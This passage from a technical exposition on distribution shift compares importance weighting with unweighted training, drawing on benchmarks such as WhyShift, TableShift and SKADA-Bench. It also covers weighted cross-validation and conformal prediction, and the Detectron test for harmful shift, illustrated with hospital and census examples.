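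The richest model needs no weights under covariate shift, but it does worst when the relation changes because it reproduces the old relation exactly.

Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives an upper bound on the target error of a source-trained classifier, with one term for the change in P(X) and another for the change in P(Y|X). The bound adds the two terms because it has to cover the worst case, so it can't reflect cases like this one, where the effects of the two changes cancel and the unweighted constant still does well.

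### How an unrecorded variable changes the relation

The drug itself need not work differently at the second hospital. Perhaps it causes the side effect only in carriers of a gene variant that neither hospital records, and all the users at the first hospital carry the variant but only a fifth of those at the second do. With z for the unrecorded variable,

> P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x, z) · P(z|x)

where the sum runs over the values of z. The risk given both x and z is the same everywhere, but P(z|x) differs between the hospitals, so P(y|x) differs too.

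A change in the input-output relation is a particular danger with tabular data, where each example is a row of recorded facts. A census form leaves out much of what determines a person's income, while a photograph usually contains everything needed to name the object in it.

### Why unlabelled target data cannot settle the matter

The two versions of the drug example have the same source data and the same unlabelled records from the second hospital, where 80% of patients take the drug. Any method that uses only these data must make the same prediction in both versions, and no constant prediction is right in both.

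*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) constructs a similar pair of tasks for a classifier. The input lies between 0 and 1, and the model predicts 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. In one instance, the source inputs are spread evenly, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. All target inputs lie above 0.9.

Unweighted training puts the cut-off at 0.7, which misclassifies only the top 10% of source inputs. Weighted training uses only inputs above 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1. If the target has the same labels as the source, the weighted model classifies every target example correctly and the unweighted model gets every one wrong. If the target's labels are 0 instead, the results are reversed.

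### Why covariate shift alone is not enough

In the second of those tasks P(Y|X) changes, but Ben-David and colleagues show that a guarantee of true covariate shift wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose the source inputs above 0.9 lie on the odd points of a very fine grid and the target inputs on the even points. No input there occurs in both populations, so P(Y|X) can't differ at any shared input, whatever labels the target has. Covariate shift holds formally, but the source labels still give no information about the target labels.

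This example violates the support condition. The condition would hold if the target's points had a tiny probability in the source, but a sample of ordinary size would almost never contain those points.

Their theorems concern covariate shift and two other assumptions:

- **Similar inputs:** the two populations give similar probabilities to every region where two models in the class could disagree.
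- **A good joint model:** some model in the class has a low error in both populations.

Covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions does not guarantee success. For any learning method and any sample sizes, there is a task on which the method misclassifies at least half of the target examples with a probability of at least one half. Similar inputs and a good joint model together do suffice, even for unweighted training and even without covariate shift, because

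> target error ≤ source error + d + λ

where d measures how different the inputs are and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any one model achieves.

These results leave open whether a bounded density ratio would help, since it rules out the grid example. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) show that it is still not enough on its own. They assume covariate shift, importance weights of at most 2, and a very simple model class that the learner knows to contain a perfect classifier for the target. The learner must come within ε of zero error with probability 1 − δ. If there are N possible inputs, no method can do this for every such task when the labelled and unlabelled samples together number fewer than

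> √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

With ε = δ = 0.1, 30 yes-or-no inputs require at least 25,000 records, and 60 such inputs require at least 830 million.

A simple case shows why this is difficult. Suppose a random half of the N possible inputs have label 1, the source covers all inputs evenly, and the target covers only the inputs with one of the two labels. Every true weight is then 2 or 0, and the perfect target classifier predicts the same label for every input. To learn which label, the learner needs a target input that also appears in the labelled source sample, but samples much smaller than √N rarely share an input.

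Real outcomes are seldom scattered at random like this, because patients with similar readings tend to have similar risks. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives a guarantee that relies on this smoothness. If labels rarely change between nearby inputs, and the source is never too sparse where the target is dense, a nearest-neighbour classifier trained only on source labels has at most twice the lowest possible target error, given enough data. But one term of the bound falls as n^(−1/(d+1)), where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input variables. With 20 variables, halving that term takes about two million times as much data. The covariate shift assumption is therefore useful only alongside an assumption about how risk varies between inputs, which must be strong if there are many variables.

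### Splitting a loss of accuracy into two parts

Target labels make it possible to measure how much a changed relation contributes to a model's loss of accuracy. Tiffany Cai and colleagues developed a method for this, called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). It compares the two relations only on inputs that are reasonably common in both populations, using a shared input distribution

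> s(x) ∝ pₛ(x) · pₜ(x) / (pₛ(x) + pₜ(x))

A source-versus-target classifier supplies the weights that make each sample follow s. If the two samples are equally large, a source example's weight is the probability that it came from the target, and a target example's weight is the probability that it came from the source. These weights never exceed 1, so they avoid the extreme values of the density ratio. The method then follows the model's loss through three steps:

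1. Move from the source inputs to the shared inputs, keeping the source relation.
2. Switch from the source relation to the target relation on the shared inputs.
3. Move from the shared inputs to the target inputs, keeping the target relation.

The method attributes the change in the second step to P(Y|X) and the changes in the other two to P(X).

In the drug example, the classifier that predicts the side effect for every user makes no errors at the first hospital. Half of the shared population takes the drug, so the classifier's error there is 0 with the source relation and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 with the target relation. At the second hospital its error is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The decomposition attributes 0.4 of this 0.64, or 62.5%, to the change in the relation and the rest to the change in the inputs. But the classifier would have made no errors if the relation had not changed, so weighting could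 not always remove the error attributed to the inputs.

### How often the relation changes in practice

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets from US census surveys and traffic records. The tasks include predicting whether a person earns at least $50,000 and whether a taxi ride takes at least 30 minutes. The source is usually one state or city and the targets are others. They tested 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations.

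They report that changes in P(Y|X) were the main cause for 80% of 169 source-target pairs on which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. Elsewhere, the paper attributes more than half of the drop to P(Y|X) in 87.2% of pairs, and more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The denominator is also uncertain, because the numbers of states, cities and years in the datasets imply 169 natural pairs in total, so some of them may not have had large drops.

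The latest version of the paper, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised August 2025), covers eight datasets, 172 source-target pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y|X) are again the most common kind of shift. Their exact share is less certain, particularly because many pairs have the same source. For example, all 50 income pairs in the 2023 version use the same state as the source.

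The next table shows the seven pairs that Liu and colleagues chose to illustrate different patterns. The last column gives R², the share of variation in target accuracy that a linear fit on source accuracy explains, across all the models they trained for that pair.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
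| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moving house, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Source accuracy was a much better guide to target accuracy in the last two rows, where the change in inputs caused most of the drop. In the other rows, choosing the model that does best on source data was less reliable.

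The last row is an artificial covariate shift. Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source from Californians up to about 25 years old and 80% of the target from older ones. Both groups live in the same state and face the same economic conditions, and the decomposition attributed none of the 11.2-point drop to P(Y|X). The exact importance weights are again 4 and 0.25, as in the drug example, and would reduce the effective sample size to 31% of the original. Even here, weighting might not recover much of the drop. Few people under 25 earn $50,000, so their incomes are easy to classify, and accuracy would fall on older people even with an ideal model.

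WhyShift is only indirectly relevant to importance weighting. If most of a performance drop comes from a change in P(Y|X), even perfect input weights leave most of the drop in place. WhyShift doesn't compare importance weighting with unweighted training, because none of its 22 methods weights the source examples to match the target inputs.

The input-output relation does not change in every dataset, however. Liu and colleagues also examined older benchmarks in which a model learns from the largest demographic group and predicts for the smallest. On these benchmarks, a model trained on the source group usually performed nearly as well as the best model trained on the target group.

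### Adding English to the census data

Liu and colleagues looked for the kinds of people whose outcomes differed most between California and Puerto Rico. They weighted both populations to the shared input distribution, trained a model on each, and fitted a small decision tree to the difference between the models' predictions. The tree picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, finance, law and education.

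Such jobs depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak mainly Spanish. The dataset did not include English proficiency, so Liu and colleagues added it from the census survey. The drop in accuracy then shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. When the relation differs because a variable z was not recorded, adding z to the inputs can make the relation the same in both places.

Adding the new variable raised accuracy in California only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so an analyst who chose inputs by their value on source data would probably have left it out. It also helped little when the target was South Dakota, so the right variable to add depends on the target.

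A recorded variable must also vary in the source to be useful. At the first hospital, every user of the drug carries the gene variant, so its records cannot show what happens to users without the variant. California has many residents with limited English, which is presumably why the remedy worked there. But English proficiency differs so much between the two places that adding it to a weighted model would lower the model's effective sample size.

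### TableShift and later comparisons

The cause is less clear in a second large benchmark, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), which compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The best conventional tree model's accuracy dropped by as little as 1.3 points, when predicting income in a new region, and as much as 34.5 points, when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer a question correctly. The benchmark included only tasks with a clear drop, so these figures don't show how common such drops are.

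In TableShift, no method consistently outperformed ordinary gradient-boosted trees, which ignore the shift. The methods designed for robustness tended to have smaller gaps between source and target accuracy, but only because their source accuracy was lower. None of the methods used target inputs, so TableShift doesn't test importance weighting either.

Gardner and colleagues found that the drop correlated with the change in P(Y), at 0.71, but not clearly with their measures of change in P(X) or P(Y|X). P(Y) can change under any kind of shift (in the drug example it rises from 20% to 80% under pure covariate shift), so this doesn't show that the tasks are label shifts. Gardner and colleagues also tentatively suggest that covariate shift may explain much of the rest, because changes in the models' predictions closely followed changes in P(X). But a fixed model's predictions depend only on its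 inputs, so this correlation would appear whether or not P(Y|X) had changed, and it gives little reason to doubt the WhyShift result.

The two benchmarks also seem to disagree about how well source accuracy predicts target accuracy. Gardner and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between the two, but they pooled all the tasks, and some tasks are easier than others in both populations. Liu and colleagues compared models within one source-target pair, which is closer to the choice an analyst faces.

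More recent work studies changes over time. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) describes TabReD, a benchmark that trains on earlier records and tests on later ones, as industrial users of tabular models have to do. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) reports that no tabular method had consistently beaten ordinary training that ignores the shift. It proposes a network trained on many synthetic datasets, which takes a whole training set as input and predicts the test outcomes in one pass. The network is meant to learn how relations tend to drift, so the method relies on an assumption about how P(Y|X) changes, whereas importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same.

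### When the wrong shift is corrected

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than making no correction. In the earlier example, 80% of pneumonia patients and 10% of everyone else cough, and 0.1% of source patients have pneumonia. At a new hospital, 13.5% of patients cough. These unlabelled data fit a covariate shift and a label shift equally well. If it is a covariate shift, a coughing patient's risk of pneumonia is unchanged, and about 0.13% of the new patients have the disease. If it is a label shift, 5% of them do.

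González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, tested this problem on Amazon reviews. Quantification means estimating how common a class is in a sample, here the share of positive reviews, without needing to label each one correctly. Two of their six methods correspond to the two answers above:

- **Probabilistic classify and count (PCC)** averages the classifier's predicted probabilities over the target sample. This is correct if P(Y|X) is unchanged and the probabilities are accurate.
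- **SLD**, named after its inventors' initials, assumes that P(X|Y) is unchanged. It adjusts the predicted probabilities to an estimated share of positives by Bayes' rule, averages them to get a new estimate, and repeats this until the estimate settles.

All methods used a logistic regression trained on 5,000 reviews and estimated the share of positives in samples of 500. González and colleagues created a label shift by changing the share of positive reviews. They created a covariate shift by changing the mix of book and electronics reviews while keeping the share of positives the same. The table shows the mean absolute error in percentage points, with a range where an entry covers shifts in both directions.

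| Shift | PCC | SLD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives changes by 50 points | 16.0–16.2 | 2.4–2.9 |
| Electronics to books, half positive | 6.5 | 20.0 |
| Books to electronics, half positive | 5.5 | 11.5 |
| Share of books changes by 50 points, positives rise from 50% to 75% | 10.8–11.3 | 2.2–3.1 |

Of the six methods, SLD performed best under label shift, and PCC was among the worst. Under covariate shift, PCC performed best, and SLD's error was two to three times as large as PCC's.

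The covariate shift test favours PCC somewhat. The share of positives never changed, so a method that always returned the training share would have been right every time, and PCC's estimates tend to stay close to that share. In the last row, where the share changed as well, SLD was clearly better, but it lost this advantage with a complete switch from electronics to books. In that case, when the positives rose to 75%, SLD's error was 23.6 points, against 21.3 for PCC.

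González and colleagues conclude that no general method can reliably identify the type of shift. They also know of no quantification method that handles an arbitrary change in P(Y|X) and expect that any solution would need new labelled examples.

### What target labels can do

A small labelled sample from the target can reveal a change that would not show up in any number of unlabelled records. Suppose the model predicts a risk of 20% for a group of patients and the true rate at the second hospital is 30%. With 64 labelled patients from that group, the difference is two standard errors. In the drug example, where the risk for users falls from 100% to 20%, the first few labels would probably be enough.

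Labels can also improve the model itself. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, tested this on 7,650 pairs of US states. They wrote each row of census data as text, used a language model to turn the text into a list of numbers, and trained a small neural network on those numbers. They then trained the network further on 32 labelled examples from the target state.

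For predicting public health insurance, this extra training improved performance by 1.2 points on average, and by 5.4 points over the 500 pairs where changes in P(Y|X) hurt performance most. Zeng and colleagues also found that, with 64 target labels, using half for training and half for choosing the model's settings worked better on two of the three datasets than using all 64 for choosing settings.

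Liu and colleagues added labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans to the Californian data used to train five standard methods. Labels from the group in which the input-output relation differed most between the two places helped more than labels from a random sample. But finding that group required labelled data from Puerto Rico, so in practice an analyst would label a random sample first and then concentrate on the groups where the model fails.

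These gains are consistent with the earlier results of Amoukou and colleagues and with the advantage of Walloon-trained models in maths. However, target labels can also help a lot just because the source sample is too small.

### Training for the worst case

Robust training needs no target data. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over a set of possible targets near the source:

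> minimise over f: max over Q in the set of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

In the drug example, suppose the set allows any share of users between 20% and 80% but keeps the source relation. The best constant is then 0.5. Its error, measured as in the first table, is 0.25 if the relation holds and 0.122 if the users' risk falls to 0.2. Both errors lie between those of the unweighted and weighted constants. The robust constant is therefore a hedge, but its set of targets didn't include the changed relation, so it did tolerably well there partly by luck.

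A set that is too small may not contain the real target, and one that is too large means training the model for populations on which it will never be used. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, DRO's results varied greatly with its settings, and its rank among the methods changed from one shift to the next. Wang and colleagues found that robust methods did no better overall than ordinary ones. The type of model and the way of choosing its settings mattered more than the shape or size of the set. DRO improved notably on the Puerto Rico task when Liu and colleagues chose its settings with labelled target data, but an analyst with such labels could also use them to check the input-output relation directly.

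## Choosing and evaluating methods without target labels

The second hospital doesn't have its patients' outcomes, so it has to choose between weighted and unweighted training using the first hospital's labels and its own unlabelled records. If it had outcomes for a few hundred of its patients, it could settle the choice by testing both models on them.

The unlabelled records can sometimes show that the choice matters little. If the hospital runs both models on its patients and their yes-or-no predictions differ for 2% of them, the two error rates can differ by at most 2 percentage points, whatever the outcomes are. For squared loss, the root mean squared errors differ by at most the root mean squared difference between the predictions. If the predictions differ a lot, the hospital still needs a way to tell which model is better.

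### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Ordinary cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on one part of the source data and tests it on the rest. It estimates the loss at the first hospital, so it tends to favour models that suit that hospital's patients. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, correct this by weighting the test losses:

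1. Split the labelled source examples into k parts, often ten.
2. For each part, train the candidate model on the other k − 1 parts.
3. Multiply the loss on each held-out example by its importance weight w(x).
4. Average these weighted losses to get the candidate's score.
5. Repeat for every candidate and choose the one with the lowest score.

The candidates can differ in any way. For example, they might be the same model trained with the weights raised to different powers, including 0, which gives unweighted training.

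The proof is easiest when each part contains a single example. The model trained without example j doesn't depend on that example, so the importance-weighting identity applies to it as to any fixed model:

> E[w(Xⱼ) · ℓ(f₋ⱼ(Xⱼ), Yⱼ)] = expected target loss of a model trained on n − 1 source examples

This holds for any loss, model or training method, but it requires the true weights and an unchanged P(Y|X).

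In one test, Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve, with source inputs centred at 1 and target inputs centred at 2. When ordinary cross-validation chose the exponent on the weights, the average target error was 0.356. With importance-weighted cross-validation, it was 0.077, close to the 0.069 achieved by the best possible choice. Estimating the weights from data increased the error only slightly.

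The mean squared weight in this example is about 15, so the 150 points have an effective sample size of about 10. That was enough because the candidates differed so much, but in most choices they differ less. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 10% of patients and one is right 2 percentage points more often. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the evaluation needs about 1,000 patients if they are equally weighted, about 2,000 with the weights of the two-hospital example, and about 90,000 with the weights of the earlier example with 50 shifted features. Highly variable weights therefore also make it harder to tell whether weighting has made the model worse.

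The scores are also skewed. In the earlier example with 100 shifted features, a typical sample of 10,000 contains almost nobody who represents a fifth of the target patients. The weighted loss is therefore usually too low, and it is right on average only because rare samples contain a patient with an enormous weight. *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection* (2018) examines how this skew affects the choice of model.

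*Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias* (2017) reduces the noise in the score with a control variate, a quantity that varies with the score and has a known average. The weights can serve as the control variate because they average 1 in the population. If they average 1.2 in a sample, the weighted loss is probably too high, and the analyst can adjust it downwards. In the paper's experiments, the adjusted score led to better settings than the plain one.

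### A test that changed more than the inputs

In *On Regularization Parameter Estimation under Covariate Shift*, Kouw and Loog (2016) reported that cross-validation chooses too small a ridge penalty even with exact weights. They drew 100 source examples from two normal classes with variance 1, centred at −1 and 1. The target classes had the same centres but different variances. The table shows the average penalty that each method chose. The last column gives the approximate penalty that would have been best if P(Y|X) had stayed the same.

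| Variance of target classes | Unweighted cross-validation | Exact weights | Best on target | Best with unchanged P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 46 | 102 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 72 | 207 | 72 |
| 4 | 4 | 77 | 296 | 100 |

At a variance of 4, using exact weights led to a penalty of 77, when the best was 296. But the setup, as Kouw and Loog describe it, is not a pure covariate shift, because classes that spread out around the same centres overlap more. The probability that an example at x = 1 belongs to the positive class falls from 88% in the source to 62% in the target. The source's slope is therefore too steep for the target, and no weighting of source examples can reveal this. Compared with the last column, the exact weights did fairly well.

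However, the noise was a problem. At variances of 2 or more, the penalties chosen with exact weights varied over twice as much between runs as those chosen without weights. At a variance of 4, weights estimated by kernel mean matching led to an average penalty of −14, which is further from the best value than the unweighted choice.

### SKADA-Bench

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024, revised October 2025) compared 20 methods that do not use deep learning, under conditions close to those the second hospital faces. Seven of the methods reweight the source examples. Most of the others transform the inputs so that the source resembles the target. The benchmark has four simulated shifts and 51 real ones from eight datasets.

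Lalou and colleagues used nested validation. They set aside a fifth of the data for testing, then split the rest again to choose each method's settings with a score that needs no target labels. They repeated this procedure with five different splits. They used target labels only to measure accuracy on the test part and to decide which score to use for each method's reported results. They picked the score that gave the highest average target accuracy on the real datasets, so the results are slightly optimistic.

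The next table shows the percentage of correct predictions under the simulated covariate shift. The simulated problem has two inputs, and no straight line separates its classes.

| Training | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only, unweighted | 80 | 88 | 89 |
| Weights from kernel density estimates | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Weights from two normal distributions | 89 | 89 | 87 |
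| Kernel mean matching | 84 | 89 | 87 |
| Nearest-neighbour weights | 81 | 89 | 88 |
| KLIEP | 80 | 88 | 88 |
| Weights from a source-versus-target classifier | 55 | 85 | 68 |
| Target labels | 91 | 92 | 89 |

Lalou and colleagues conclude that reweighting significantly outperforms source-only training when the classifier is linear, but this is true of only three of the seven methods, which gained 4 to 9 points. KLIEP, nearest-neighbour weights and a method designed for label shift hardly helped. Classifier-based weights lost 25 points, perhaps because the classifier used to compute them was so confident that a few examples received most of the weight.

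No weighting method improved the more flexible support vector machine by more than a point. Switching from logistic regression to the unweighted support vector machine helped about as much as giving logistic regression the best weights.

On the real datasets, weighting mostly gave about the same accuracy as source-only training. The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Linear mapping" stretches and shifts the source inputs so that their mean and covariance match the target's.

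| Dataset | Source only | KLIEP | Kernel mean matching | Weights from two normal distributions | Linear mapping | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office31 (photographs) | 65 | 65 | 64 | 22 | 66 | 89 |
| Office Home (pictures) | 56 | 56 | 54 | 44 | 57 | 80 |
| MNIST/USPS (digits) | 54 | 54 | 52 | 11 | 64 | 96 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 59 | 60 | 70 | 54 | 82 | 100 |
| Amazon reviews | 70 | 69 | 57 | 55 | 70 | 73 |
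| Mushrooms | 72 | 72 | 74 | 51 | 76 | 100 |
| Phishing websites | 91 | 91 | 91 | 46 | 91 | 97 |
| Brain signals | 55 | 55 | 52 | 25 | 61 | 64 |

Lalou and colleagues suspect that many target inputs had no counterpart in the source, which would violate the support condition. In such cases, tuning often selected settings that made KLIEP's weights nearly equal, so its results don't show that highly unequal weights are harmless.

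The method that computes weights from two normal distributions had no setting that tuning could use to flatten them. Its weights were among the best on the simulated shift, but accuracy fell to about chance level on the digits (50 inputs) and the brain signals (253 inputs).

Better tuning would not have helped KLIEP much. When Lalou and colleagues chose the settings using target labels, which are unavailable in practice, its accuracy rose by at most 3 points on any dataset. Kernel mean matching improved from 57% to 66% on Amazon reviews, but source-only training still did better.

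Linear mapping had the best average rank of the 20 methods. It suits shifts in which the same object produces different inputs, such as when the camera changes. These shifts change P(Y|X).

### How reliable the selection scores are

Lalou and colleagues also checked how closely each selection score followed true accuracy on the target. The correlation was 0.56 for importance-weighted validation and 0.71 for circular validation, which works as follows:

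1. Adapt a model from the source to the target and predict the target labels.
2. Treat these predictions as true labels and adapt a second model back to the source.
3. Compare the second model's predictions with the real source labels.

Circular validation doesn't depend on a few heavily weighted examples, which may explain its advantage, but it can miss errors that the return step happens to reverse. Three other scores had correlations of at most 0.06. One was Deep Embedded Validation, a form of importance-weighted validation with a step to reduce variance, so adding such a step does not guarantee a useful score.

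Even with the two best scores, a value close to 1 could go with a true accuracy anywhere between 50% and 100%. Like the correlation that Gardner and colleagues report, these correlations pool all the datasets, so they may well be lower among candidates on a single dataset.

### Measuring with weights instead of training with them

Weights can help measure a model's performance even when they don't help fit it. If a model is well-specified, the unweighted fit is right for both hospitals, but its average loss may still differ between them, as in the two-hospital example (0.14 and 0.22).

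Estimating one number also takes less data than fitting a model. With an effective sample size of 50, a weighted estimate of a 20% error rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That estimate is rough but informative, whereas 50 examples are very few for fitting a model with 20 coefficients.

### Weighted conformal prediction

For a numerical outcome, such as length of stay, conformal prediction usually puts a range around each prediction in four steps:

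1. Train the model on part of the source data.
2. Measure the size of its errors on the remaining labelled examples, the calibration set.
3. Find the width q that contains 90% of those errors, with a small allowance for the size of the set.
4. Report f(x) ± q for each new patient.

If new patients come from the same distribution as the calibration set, the ranges contain the true outcome at least 90% of the time on average, however poor the model is. A covariate shift removes this guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong by more than 4 days for 5% of younger patients and 30% of older ones. A range of ±4 days then covers 90% of outcomes at the first hospital, where 20% of patients are older, but only 80% at the second, where 60% are older.

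In 2019 Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas introduced a weighted version that changes only the third step. It chooses the smallest q for which

> (total weight of calibration examples with errors up to q) ≥ 0.9 · (total weight of all calibration examples + w(x))

where w(x) is the new patient's own weight. With exact weights and an unchanged P(Y|X), this restores the guarantee. If the new patient is very unlike the calibration set, no finite q satisfies the condition. With 1,000 calibration examples whose weights average 1, this happens when w(x) exceeds about 111, and the method then gives an infinitely wide range.

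In *Safe and reliable transport of prediction models to new healthcare settings*, Tuwani and Beam (2023) tested both versions on intensive care records from US hospitals. They trained models at one hospital, applied them at another and aimed for 90% coverage. A classifier could easily tell the hospitals' patients apart, scoring a random patient from the target hospital higher than one from the source hospital 94% of the time on average. The table shows how often coverage fell below 90%, and the average size of the ranges or sets of possible answers.

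| Task | Missed target, unweighted | Missed target, weighted | Size, unweighted | Size, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 63% | 5% | 1.31 | 1.64 |
| Which of 8 conditions a patient has | 78% | 27% | 4.85 | 6.81 |
| Remaining days in intensive care | 60% | 10% | 7.9 | 33.97 |

Weighting greatly improved coverage but made the predictions much vaguer. For deaths, a prediction set can contain one or both outcomes. If no set was empty, the weighted method included both outcomes for 64% of patients. About 8% of patients in the whole cohort died in hospital, so at a hospital with that death rate, predicting survival for everyone would cover about 92% of outcomes. For length of stay, the average predicted range was 34 days wide, while a typical stay in intensive care lasted just over two days.

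Tuwani and Beam take the improved coverage as evidence that covariate shift was the main difference between the hospitals. The wider prediction ranges weaken this inference, because a wide enough range covers the outcome under any kind of shift. If the inputs were normally distributed with equal variances, hospitals this easy to tell apart would have a mean squared weight of about 125. A calibration set of a few hundred patients would then be only as informative as a few equally weighted patients. That alone would often make the method produce very wide ranges.

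Coverage on average also doesn't guarantee coverage within each group. For deaths, the weighted method reached 90% coverage in five of six ethnic groups, while the unweighted method did so in one. For length of stay, the weighted method fell short of the target when results were broken down by ethnicity.

Weighted ranges still have an advantage over weighted training. In the Belgian study, weighting changed the model, and coverage fell as low as 38%. Weighting the ranges leaves the model unchanged, and variable weights mostly produce wide ranges, which a doctor can see.

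### Testing whether a shift is harmful

A classifier that tells two hospitals apart shows that their inputs differ, but not whether the difference matters for the model. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test called the Detectron, which asks whether the source data determine the model's predictions for the new patients. If another model fits the source data equally well but gives the new patients different predictions, the source data offer little reason to trust either one. The test works as follows:

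1. Take the model in use and a small unlabelled sample from the target.
2. Train a second model to predict the source labels correctly and, where possible, to contradict the first model on the target sample. Contradicting it on the whole sample counts for less than getting one more source example right.
3. Remove the target examples on which the models disagree and train another model on the rest, up to five in all.
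4. Record the share of the target sample on which any new model disagreed with the original.
5. Repeat the procedure 100 times with unused source examples in place of the target sample. Report a harmful shift if the target's share is higher than in 95% of these runs.

A variant of the test measures how uncertain the models' combined predictions are instead of counting disagreements. Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on three shifts that lowered accuracy. The table shows its detection rates in per cent, with the best result among seven other methods in brackets.

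| Shift | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records, between health systems | 45 (15) | 88 (51) | 100 (98) |
| Tissue slides, between hospitals | 97 (42) | 100 (62) | 100 (89) |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, newly collected | 35 (33) | 56 (52) | 92 (74) |

The advantage is largest with very small samples, so a hospital could run the test in its first days of using a model. The test gave false alarms 5% of the time when there was no shift, but this rate doesn't measure how often it gives a false alarm when a shift is harmless. Suppose the first hospital never used blood-pressure monitor B and its records include the make. Another model could then disagree with the original on every patient measured with B without losing accuracy on the first hospital's data, and the test would indicate harm even though both makes give identical readings. If 5% of the first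 hospital's patients had been measured with B, disagreeing on them would reduce accuracy on that hospital's data.

The test can also miss a harmful shift. A very flexible model may disagree with the original model almost as easily on new source patients as on target patients, so the two shares would hardly differ.

### A sequence of checks

An analyst at the second hospital could go through these steps in order:

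1. **Compare the weighted and unweighted predictions on target inputs.** If they barely differ, the unweighted model is the simpler choice. It is worth looking at individual predictions too, because in the Belgian study weighting barely moved the average predicted score but greatly reduced the lowest one.
2. **Find out which inputs separate the source from the target.** Basing the weights only on inputs related to the outcome reduced the damage from weighting in the Belgian study. If the effective sample size is still very small, full weights are unlikely to help.
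3. **Try a more flexible model.** In the simulated shift of Lalou and colleagues, an unweighted support vector machine did about as well as the best weighted logistic regression.
4. **If the model must stay simple, use the weights cautiously.** Averaging over several powers of the weights worked better for Zhang and colleagues than choosing one power. Amoukou and colleagues did better by correcting an unweighted model than by training a new one with weights. A small difference in weighted cross-validation scores is no reason to prefer one candidate.
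5. **Use weights to estimate the target loss and to calibrate ranges.** If the ranges are as wide as those for length of stay in Tuwani and Beam's study, the source data say too little about the new patients.
6. **Test for a harmful shift once the first patients arrive.** With 20 patients, the Detectron found the shift in the heart disease data 88% of the time.
7. **Collect some target labels anyway.** None of the other checks can rule out a change in P(Y|X). A random sample of 100 labelled patients measures a 20% error rate with a standard error of 4 percentage points, without any weights or any assumption about the shift.
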